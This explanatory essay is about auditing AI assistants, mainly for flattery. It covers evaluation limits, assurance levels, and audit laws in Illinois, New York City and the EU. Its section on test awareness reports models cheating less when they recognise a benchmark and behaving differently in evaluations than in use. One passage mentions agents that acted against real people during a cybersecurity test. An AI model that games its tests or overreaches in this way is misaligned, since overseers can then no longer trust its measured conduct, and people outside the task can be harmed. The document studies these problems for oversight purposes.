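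These figures assume that the tests resemble real use, that they are independent of one another, and that whoever grades the answers recognises every failure. Running 100 prompts 3,000 times each produces 300,000 answers but reveals little about the millions of other things people ask.

Long conversations multiply the work. If a fault appears only after 100 exchanges, 300,000 tests require 30 million exchanges, with a person or a program playing the user in each. Personal details make testing harder still, because an assistant with memory may respond to what a particular person has confided over months, and a tester with a new account has no such history. An auditor would also have to start again about every ten weeks if updates came at the pace of GPT-4o's, because a clean result for one version is weak evidence about the next.

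She can run far fewer tests if she knows where to look. Suppose the assistant fails only users who are losing touch with reality, who account for 1% of conversations, and that it fails them in one in 1,000 of their conversations. The overall failure rate is one in 100,000, but about 3,000 tests that realistically imitate these users would probably be enough to expose the problem. She can use conversation logs and complaints to identify such groups. She can also use white-box methods, which use the model's internals to search for inputs that make it fail. Targeted tests and white-box methods are both good at finding failures, but she can't use either to estimate how common failures are among all users unless she also knows how often the conditions for failure arise.

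### When models suspect a test

More tests do not help if the assistant behaves differently when tested. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report by Britain's AI Security Institute, recent models often suspect that they are being tested. Researchers usually mean by this that the model mentions the possibility in the text it writes while working through a problem.

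The institute's staff had expected oversight to get harder. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) used 25 interviews with experts to assess how audits, monitoring and investigations were likely to change. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had found that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model were weakening, some faster than expected.

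A small experiment suggests how much recognising a test might change a model's behaviour. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and chose the sentence because it had looked most telling in earlier tests. The task was also nothing like an ordinary chat. But if recognising a test reduced flattery by the same proportion, an auditor whose tests were recognisable would underestimate flattery about fivefold, however many tests she ran.

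Models can also do worse in tests than in real use. In a study published by OpenAI, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and other obstacles during long tasks. All six made the right choice less often in evaluations than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference to its scores, but telling it the evaluation's purpose moved them substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. An auditor therefore cannot correct her results by assuming that models always behave better when they suspect a test.

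Deeper access helps an auditor measure test awareness. Anthropic has studied it in Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, by examining the model's internals during automated audits. A judge model classified the awareness as having shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. A black-box auditor could not have produced even the 43% figure, because some of this awareness never appears in the text. An auditor with access to real conversations could compare the assistant's conduct in tests with its conduct in use, as Hsu and Arnesen did.

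OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists prepared tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, and acknowledges that each has weaknesses. An outside auditor who sees only the prepared tests is limited by their weaknesses and has nothing to check them against.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how much access the auditor had. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. A level describes how confident the auditor is in her findings, so an audit at a high level could in principle find that a company's safeguards are poor.

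| Level | Duration | Typical access | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions; token probabilities; power to switch filters on and off; a few internal documents | Some. The auditor largely takes the company's word and would miss deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of training and test logs; some training data; records of decisions; staff interviews | Moderate. She relies mainly on evidence she has gathered and can catch negligence or cherry-picked results, but not sophisticated fraud |
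| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | High. She would catch most concealment, but not extremely sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; several independent teams; short-notice inspections | Very high, even if the company is actively trying to deceive her |

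Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for the most capable AI systems in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. When they wrote, nobody could carry out an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit. They envision AAL-4 for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. An auditor needs far less assurance than that to find out whether a chatbot flatters people.

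An AAL-1 auditor could have detected the fault in the GPT-4o update if she had thought to test for flattery, because she would have had both versions and a few weeks to compare them. An AAL-2 auditor might have found it even without that test, because she could have interviewed the staff who thought the new version felt off. She could also have checked that the version she tested was the one OpenAI released. At either level, the finding would soon have gone out of date. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each audit to state the version and settings it covers, and to lapse when those change materially. There is not yet any agreement on how big a change in an assistant's behaviour should count as material.

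Companies have begun to give some evaluators much more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would have "employee-like access". Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described a six-week project in which the evaluator's staff would work at OpenAI's offices and review the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. They may find gaps like the one that let the flattering GPT-4o through. These arrangements go deeper than AAL-1 in some respects, but they are new and depend on the companies' consent.

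### Privacy, trade secrets and security

Access to conversation logs is the hardest kind to reconcile with users' interests. People tell assistants about their illnesses, marriages and employers without having chosen to share those details with an auditor. Deleting a name does little to protect someone whose story identifies them.

One way around this is to let auditors run tests on the data without seeing it. Casper and colleagues describe a system in which auditors develop their tests on mock models and data, then submit them to run on the real ones. To audit logs this way, an auditor could write and refine a search for dangerous flattery using invented conversations. The company would run the search on its own servers and return only counts. The auditor would have to trust the company to run it properly, but could check by planting conversations through ordinary accounts and seeing whether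 the search found them.

Data donation lets researchers obtain chats without going through the company. Users download their own chat histories and give them to researchers, who can then study months of real use by the same person. Donors are unlikely to be typical users, so researchers can learn from their chats how an assistant goes wrong over time but cannot estimate how often. The chats may also contain secrets about friends and relatives who have not consented.

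Trade secrets are easier to protect, because other industries already let outsiders see valuable information under controls. Casper and colleagues suggest secure rooms on the company's premises, where auditors bound by confidentiality agreements could examine a model without taking a copy. They compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to nuclear facilities. They also note that a company's own employees may be the greater risk, since rivals regularly try to hire them. Brundage and colleagues add that a secure environment should keep the company from watching the auditor's tests, because a company that saw them could prepare its next model for them. Software for protecting both sides' secrets exists, but by January 2026 developers had tried it only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

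A company may still keep evidence from the public after an auditor has seen it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR had published a few weeks earlier, had no redactions, although Anthropic had the right to veto it. That review relied solely on a document the company had written.

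The deeper audit was the better one, but readers had to take more of it on trust. METR reduced the problem by disclosing that Anthropic had made redactions and by listing important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Brundage and colleagues also want unredacted reports sent to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to draw an adverse conclusion rather than just leave a gap. Secrecy about what an assistant says should be easier to limit than secrecy about research methods, because a rival gains little from learning that ChatGPT praises bad business plans.

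Auditors, like companies, face a security problem. A stolen set of weights could let criminals run a model without its filters, so every additional copy or login needs protection. Testing can also cause harm. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. The institute paused its riskiest tests, then tightened its control of internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. Most audits of conversation do not need such dangerous experiments, so a company should not be able to refuse these audits on the same grounds.

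Researchers without a company's invitation may breach its terms of use by testing whether its assistant will break its rules. The company could then close their accounts or sue them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies promise to do neither to people who research safety in good faith and responsibly disclose the flaws they find. To stop impostors from using the promise as cover, a company could let universities or other trusted bodies vouch for researchers, or offer an independent appeal when it suspends an account.

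Brundage and colleagues support safe harbours in law as well as in company policy, provided researchers follow established good practice and the protection does not leave injured people with nobody to hold liable. A safe harbour lets many more people test an assistant and publish what they find without depending on the company's goodwill to keep their accounts. It does not give them a right to see logs, weights or minutes.

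## What an audit is measured against

Even an independent auditor with every document she asks for needs a criterion, a written requirement to compare the evidence with. Financial auditors use accounting standards that the audited company did not write. AI auditors have few such standards. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which proposes modelling AI audits on financial ones, found almost no agreed practices, procedures or standards for compliance audits. Whoever orders an AI audit therefore has a lot of freedom to choose the criterion, and a favourable report means little if that criterion is weak.

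### Promises, process and behaviour

An auditor can check whether a company kept its own promises, whether it followed a process the law requires, or whether its assistant behaves acceptably. A company can pass the first two checks even if its assistant behaves badly.

Suppose a company promises to test its assistant for flattery in 2,000 conversations before each release, publish the result, and have its head of safety sign off. The law also requires it to write a risk assessment and explain how it will deal with each risk. The current version of the assistant endorses users' mistaken or dangerous ideas in 5% of the test conversations, and the new version in 15%. The company publishes the figure, and the head of safety signs off. The risk assessment records the increase and the company's commitment to watch for complaints, and the company then releases the new version.

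The company will pass an audit of its promises, because it ran the tests, published the result and got the signature, and it will pass an audit of the legal process, because it has a risk assessment that covers flattery. Yet by the company's own figures, the assistant has become three times as likely to endorse a dangerous idea, such as a user's plan to stop taking his heart medication. An auditor could fail the assistant only under a criterion for its behaviour, such as a ceiling of 5%, or a rule that no version may flatter more than the one it replaces.

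Promises and behaviour are harder to separate when a company promises a result, as OpenAI arguably did when its Model Spec discouraged sycophancy. But that promise is so vague that an auditor has to decide how much flattery would break it.

Legislators have practical reasons to prefer promises and process. An auditor can check both using records and interviews, and nobody in government has to decide what an assistant should say. Process also matters in its own right, since a company that skips its tests and releases a good version may release a bad one next time. But if auditors judge a company by its own promises, the company has a reason to promise little. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers assessors a rubric that grades both the maturity of a company's process and the quality of the outcomes.

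### Illinois's audit law

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had similar laws for the largest AI developers, but Illinois was the first state to require those developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026, a law firm's summary).

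The audit duty applies to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A small company that builds a chatbot on somebody else's model does not need an audit, no matter how many people use the chatbot.

From January 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it manages catastrophic risks. The Act lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including the company's risk thresholds, its use of outside testers and its protection of model weights. On most of these subjects, the company decides what to promise. For example, it sets its own thresholds and decides how much a model must change before the company has to publish a new report on the model's risks. If it materially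 revises the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The first annual audits are also due from January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, if that is later. The auditor checks compliance with the section of the Act that contains these duties. That section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor has to compare the company's public statements with its records. The audit does not have to cover the duty to report serious safety incidents to the state, which is in a different section.

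The auditor's central question is whether the company has "substantially complied", a phrase the Act does not define. A company that published a revised framework a week late would presumably pass. Competent auditors might disagree about a company that assessed the risks of three new models but skipped a fourth. Readers may learn more from other parts of the audit report, because the auditor must describe and explain every material deviation and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real power.

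The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of the most advanced models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as under California's registration law. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, though the developer can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict the auditor's notes.

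Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. The company makes the redactions itself and may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why. If the officials ask for the report, the Act entitles them only to a redacted version. A regulator who suspects that the company has hidden an embarrassing finding by calling it a trade secret would need some other legal power to check.

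An unfavourable audit does not itself bring a penalty, but the Attorney General can sue a company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework, and the report might provide evidence.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes most of what assistants say from the audit. A risk counts only if the model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft. Information does not count if people could find it in much the same form without an AI model.

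An assistant that teaches a terrorist to make a nerve agent could fall within this definition. The definition excludes the suicides that the attorneys general cited in their December 2025 letter. It would also exclude false medical advice that killed hundreds of people, because they would not die in a single incident and bad medical advice is not on the list. Flattery, invented facts and political bias are excluded too. The hypothetical company whose assistant flattered users in 15% of tests could receive an audit in Illinois that found no problems, and the auditor would not need to read any ordinary conversations.

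Legislators could reasonably start with catastrophes. The three state laws define them in nearly the same way, though New York's threshold is 100 people. California's separate audits of children's chatbots cover some everyday harms. SB 315 offers almost no protection to an adult in Illinois who asks an assistant about chest pain.

### Whether anyone can do these audits

Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Critics of such mandates object that these standards and practices, and the profession that would apply them, hardly exist for AI. Some supporters of private auditing largely agree. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, argues for licensing private verifiers but concedes that the necessary tests do not exist yet, and that nobody can say how much testing is enough to call a system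 safe. It also acknowledges that only a few small organisations do the strongest independent testing.

The article responds that a licensing scheme would create the missing profession by attracting investment and talent. *AI Gatekeepers* (2026) discusses who might take up the work: established auditors, new entrants, or bodies with public accreditation. Under the Illinois Act, an auditor can meet the competence rule by contracting with specialists, so established firms could take part. An accounting firm, for example, could examine the company's controls and hire a few researchers to explain the models.

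This reply is convincing for audits of promises and process. Checking whether a company followed its own written procedures is close to what accounting firms already do, and Illinois gave them about 18 months to prepare. The reply is less convincing for audits of behaviour, because demand can fund research into better tests without any guarantee that the research will succeed by a statutory deadline. Auditors facing that deadline may also settle for whatever they can already measure, as happened in New York.

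### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). Employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or employees up for promotion must have an independent auditor check the tools every year for differences in results by sex, race and ethnicity. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

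The main measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) give the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's ratio is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. Under the "four-fifths rule", a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum, so it does not forbid them to use a tool with a ratio of 0.3, though other discrimination laws still apply.

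Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents on the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%).

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of human staff. Each employer decides for itself whether its use of a tool meets that description, so two employers could use identical software and one could be exempt because its managers say they give the score less weight. When the students found no report, the employer might have had no such tool, considered itself exempt, or kept a completed audit private. Wright and colleagues call this "null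 compliance" because an outsider cannot tell whether the missing report is a violation.

Wright and colleagues found that nearly all the ratios in the audits employers did publish were above 0.8. But employers had good reason to publish only favourable results, because a low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, and the lawsuit could cost far more than the fine for not publishing.

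Gerchick and colleagues later gathered every audit they could find, 116 in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The city kept no central collection, and some companies replaced old audits with new ones, so the search took six researchers hundreds of hours. Many audits were missing demographic data on applicants, which can change the result. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.84, which is above the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. If it also rejected 40 women whose sex was not recorded, the women's rate would fall to 42 in 140 and the ratio to 0.6. After allowing for missing data, Gerchick and colleagues found that many of the tools could be in breach of the rule.

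*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city rules also left it to auditors, or whoever set their standards, to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor could leave out some of the historical data, such as a particular period, if the report disclosed this.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by waiting for complaints. In testimony on another bill, the department reported that it had not received many and described its approach as "education-first". The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The Comptroller's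 staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The small number of complaints is therefore a poor measure of how well employers were behaving. Applicants were also unlikely to complain if no employer had told them that software was screening them.

The department checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff later checked the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems. Department staff had not followed their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

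The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found only around 20 employers that had completed and published an audit. It concluded that New York's law "resoundingly failed" to create a strong auditing profession that made hiring fairer. This weakens the argument that requiring audits will produce the auditors to carry them out. The law created some business for auditors, but an employer could avoid paying for an audit by deciding that the law did not apply to it.

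### Europe's audits of the largest platforms

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires yearly independent audits of "very large" platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designates these services by name, so their operators cannot decide for themselves that the law doesn't apply to them, as New York's employers could. Among other duties, the operators must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as harm to minors, elections or users' mental well-being. They must publish the auditors' reports, and an auditor who gives less than a fully positive opinion must recommend specific remedies.

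Europe's mandate did bring in auditors, mostly large accounting firms that already dominated financial auditing. Of the eight social media platforms in the first round, EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn, according to the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). X hired the consultancy FTI Consulting.

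The auditors' opinions were surprisingly harsh. In 2024 they reported on 19 services, and every report except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions, according to Gjorgjiev's (2026) review of the first two rounds. In 2025 the scope grew to 23 services, but Temu and the pornography site XNXX had published no report by December. Of the other 21, 19 received negative opinions overall, Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and only Stripchat, a pornographic video-chat site, received a fully positive one.

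A platform can meet most of its duties and still fail overall. KPMG (2026) counted the auditors' separate verdicts and found that positive ones rose from 72% in the first year to 79% in the second, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. KPMG, itself one of the auditors, describes this as a steady improvement. The platforms may well have improved, but the auditors could also have become more lenient. Nobody repeats a random sample of the audits to find out which, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

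The way auditors apply the criteria gives grounds for doubt. Under the EU's detailed rules for these audits, reproduced by Eurlexa, a positive opinion means the auditor has concluded with a "reasonable level of assurance" that the platform complied. But the platform supplies benchmarks for its own compliance, and an auditor who dislikes them can say so in her comments and still give a positive opinion. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared reports on eight platforms popular with influencers to see how auditors had handled a duty on disclosing paid promotion. The auditors appeared to understand the duty differently and tested it with varying rigour, yet they found all eight platforms compliant. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, examined reports on 19 services and found that auditors also had significant trouble verifying what platforms disclose about themselves.

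The platforms also choose their own auditors. Of the 19 services that had published two rounds of reports, only AliExpress and X changed firms, according to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). X's first auditor, FTI, had written a relatively critical report. It gave negative opinions even on matters the Commission was already investigating, including X's handling of systemic risks, which broke with the practice that EY, Deloitte and KPMG were trying to establish. This does not prove that X dropped FTI because of its criticism, but other auditors who want repeat business will have noticed the change.

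### ChatGPT joins the European scheme

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, according to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, so no auditor has yet reported on ChatGPT.

The audit may cover only part of ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Many conversations involve no web search. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and its decision does not appear to treat the functions separately. Snapchat is a precedent for covering only search, because the Commission designated it for its social network and not for its private messaging. But the DSA requires a company to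 assess risks from the design of its service and "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case that the chat function is one.

Suppose a man spends three months telling ChatGPT about a conspiracy against him, and it agrees with him throughout without searching the web. On the narrow reading, an auditor could ignore those conversations. On the broad one, OpenAI would have to assess the risk they pose to users' mental well-being and take steps to reduce it, and the auditor would have to judge whether it had done so. The DSA would then come much closer to regulating everyday answers than Illinois's law does, though OpenAI would still supply benchmarks for the audit.

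Designation also gives outsiders a way to check the auditor's work. Researchers vetted by the authorities can request OpenAI's data to study systemic risks and assess whether its countermeasures are adequate. If a university team found that ChatGPT often reinforced users' delusions and the auditor had reported no problem, the Commission would have reason to question the audit criteria as well as the product.

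### Why mandates fall short

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation in Washington, set out its conditions for useful outside assessment in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026). CDT warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect companies more than the public. It cites New York's law as one whose scope was apparently too narrow to change what employers did.

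A law can be too narrow in the products it covers or in the harms it covers. New York's law covered too few products because its definition of a hiring tool depended on how managers described their own decisions. Illinois avoided that mistake by basing coverage on computing power and revenue, which are much harder to argue about than the weight a manager gives to a score. But the Illinois law's list of harms is so short that an auditor can examine the right company and still miss what most users would want to know.

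A law that settles which companies it covers can still leave them discretion over their audits. A developer in Illinois chooses its own thresholds and redacts its own audit report, and a platform in Europe supplies its own benchmarks. Some of this is reasonable, because the company knows its systems best and a legislature cannot write a test for each new model. It would be safer if somebody else had to approve the company's choices before the audit began, but neither New York nor Illinois requires this.

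Agreeing on measures is harder than fixing a definition. A companion article, CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), says it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want, and notes that there is little agreement about the main risks. *AI Gatekeepers* suggests that auditors publish their testing methods and standards in aggregate, alongside a compact score or certificate for each audited system. Other researchers could then criticise a weak flattery test before every auditor had adopted it. Publishing a score without its method would be worse than publishing no score, because people would compare assistants on a number that nobody could check.

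People also tend to assume an audit covered more than it did. According to Gerchick and colleagues, when New York's law took effect, news outlets reported that employers would have to prove their software was free of racial and gender bias. The law required employers only to publish some ratios. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Miranda Bogen, who leads CDT's AI Governance Lab, warns against laws that appear to achieve their goals but don't. Under such laws, companies can point to the audit when someone asks for more.

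From 2028, a developer in Illinois will be able to advertise truthfully that an independent auditor found it in substantial compliance with the state's AI safety law. A parent choosing an assistant for a teenager could easily think the auditor had checked how the assistant talks to teenagers. The law requires the auditor to describe the audit's methods and the information reviewed, but not to list the harms the audit didn't examine. Legislators could fix this by requiring the published summary to open with a sentence saying that the audit did not cover the accuracy of the assistant's answers, its flattery of users or its effect on their mental health.

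## Turning an ethical principle into an enforceable rule

An auditor can hold a company to a principle such as "do not flatter people into harm" only after somebody has turned it into a rule. Such a rule needs to specify who must follow it, how to test for a breach, who enforces it and what the consequence is. For a speed limit, these are the driver, a number that a radar gun can check, the police officer and the fine. A request on a poster to drive considerately specifies only who should follow it.

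### What behaviour specifications commit a company to

OpenAI describes the Model Spec as its "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). On 29 October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Its models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people value. OpenAI also retired much of its detailed guidance on style. It reasons in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

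Anthropic published its equivalent, a long constitution for its Claude models, in January 2026. The constitution absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping anyone build a weapon that could cause mass casualties. Otherwise Anthropic mostly explains the values it wants Claude to have and relies on the model's judgment. It tells Claude not to be sycophantic or encourage reliance that users would reject if they thought about it. Anthropic also lists things it will try to do itself, such as explain its reasoning and ask for feedback, but it makes these commitments to Claude, not to Claude's users.

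Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. It requires a model to accept shutdown, and to fail a task that it could finish only by working around the rules. The draft does not yet govern any product. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the company had not yet used it in training and plans a revision to guide development from 2027.

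These documents are weak as rules in all four parts. They mostly tell a model how to behave, but a model cannot pay a fine or lose a licence, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers users a remedy if its model behaves differently. The tests for breach are precise for the absolute prohibitions and loose almost everywhere else. The company decides whether a breach has occurred and whether to retrain the model, withdraw an update or do nothing. It can also rewrite the document at any time without consulting anyone outside the company.

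Written principles still have some value. Staff can cite them when arguing about a launch, and critics can compare them with what the assistant does. People could call the April 2025 version of GPT-4o a failure by OpenAI's own standards because OpenAI had written that its models should not flatter.

### When a broken promise becomes unlawful deception

In the United States, consumer law can give a published promise an enforcer and a consequence for breaking it. Under the Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy statement on deception, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The Commission does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. State attorneys general enforce similar state laws.

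Most of a behaviour specification would be a poor basis for such a case because it describes aims, such as "The assistant should not flatter users". OpenAI has acknowledged that its released models do not fully live up to the Model Spec. Courts have also been lenient about aims. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by Hewlett-Packard shareholders, who said the company had misled them by promoting its ethics code while its chief executive was breaking it. The court called such codes "inherently aspirational". The same reasoning would help an AI company, though a court might be stricter in a case about consumers rather than investors.

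The company takes a much bigger risk when it describes its own practices. An investigator could check a claim like "We test every new version for flattery before release" against the company's records. A parent might choose an assistant because of that claim, which would make it material. The Commission brought such a case in 2011, accusing Facebook of breaking its promises about users' privacy. Facebook settled and accepted an order governing its future conduct. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order.

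This process can be slow. Eight years passed between the accusation and the payment. The Commission usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, only for later breaking an order or a specific regulation. A company can also protect itself by making no definite promises, but legislators can prevent this by requiring them. California's SB 1119 requires a company that lets children use a companion chatbot to publish a child safety policy describing how it prevents harm, and to keep that policy accurate.

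### Precise rules and broad standards

Whoever writes a test for breach has to decide how precise to make it. A precise rule, such as "no more than one compliment per reply", settles most questions in advance. With a broad standard, such as "no disproportionate praise", somebody has to decide afterwards whether a particular reply broke it.

A program could check the one-compliment rule across a million conversations overnight. But a company could obey the rule and still train its assistant to give one extravagant compliment, or to agree with everything the user says without complimenting anyone. A judge applying a broad standard could recognize the extravagant compliment as flattery, but the company couldn't be sure beforehand how the judge would rule, and two judges might rule differently.

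Louis Kaplow, a law professor, argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so rules are worth writing when the same situation comes up often. Assistants hold billions of conversations, which is a strong argument for rules. But those conversations have little in common, and companies change their products so often that a rule written for one version may not suit the next.

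SB 1119 uses both. By default, a child may spend no more than an hour in one continuous session and two hours a day with a single company's chatbots. An auditor can check these limits with a test account and a clock. But a child who has used up the two hours can easily get around the limit by switching to another company's chatbot.

California's legislators replaced a fixed rule for chatbot reminders with a flexible standard. SB 243, the state's 2025 chatbot law, required companies to remind users they knew to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that they were talking to a machine. SB 1119 instead requires usage reminders, and a notice about AI repeated "periodically during extended interactions". Companies can now fit the notice to the conversation, but they can also choose a long interval and wait to see whether a prosecutor objects.

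AI companies are moving in the same direction with their own documents. OpenAI's October revision and Anthropic's constitution both rely more on the model's judgment than on detailed instructions. This may well produce better answers in unforeseen situations, but it makes compliance harder for outsiders to check. An outsider can check a rule about style by reading transcripts, but to check for "care" she must first decide what care would have required. A company could help by publishing a few hundred graded replies with each value, so that outsiders could see how it applies the value and challenge its decisions.

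### What stands behind a doctor's or lawyer's code

Medicine and law also depend on broad standards, and they have had much longer to build institutions that apply them. The American Bar Association's model rules require a lawyer to exercise independent judgment and "render candid advice", even when the client will not like it, which is close to a rule against sycophancy. The association cannot enforce its model rules, but state courts adopt versions of them as binding. A client can complain to a disciplinary office, which investigates, and the court can reprimand, suspend or disbar the lawyer.

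The American Medical Association's code of ethics is not itself law, but state medical boards can suspend or revoke a doctor's licence for unprofessional conduct. Hospitals must check a national data bank of serious disciplinary actions before they let a doctor practise there, so a doctor cannot easily escape a bad record by moving to another state.

These professions have several things that AI companies lack. The duty falls on a named person, who needs a licence to work and can lose it. The duty still applies when an employer orders the person to break it. A junior lawyer who breaks the rules on a supervisor's instructions is still responsible, unless the question was arguable and the supervisor resolved it reasonably. Lawyers must report serious misconduct by other lawyers. Decades of rulings have given vague phrases such as "candid advice" a fairly settled meaning.

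Nobody needs a licence to train an assistant or to decide when to release one. When OpenAI managers launched the flattering update against the advice of some of their experts, there was no professional body that could hold the managers to account or take a complaint from the experts.

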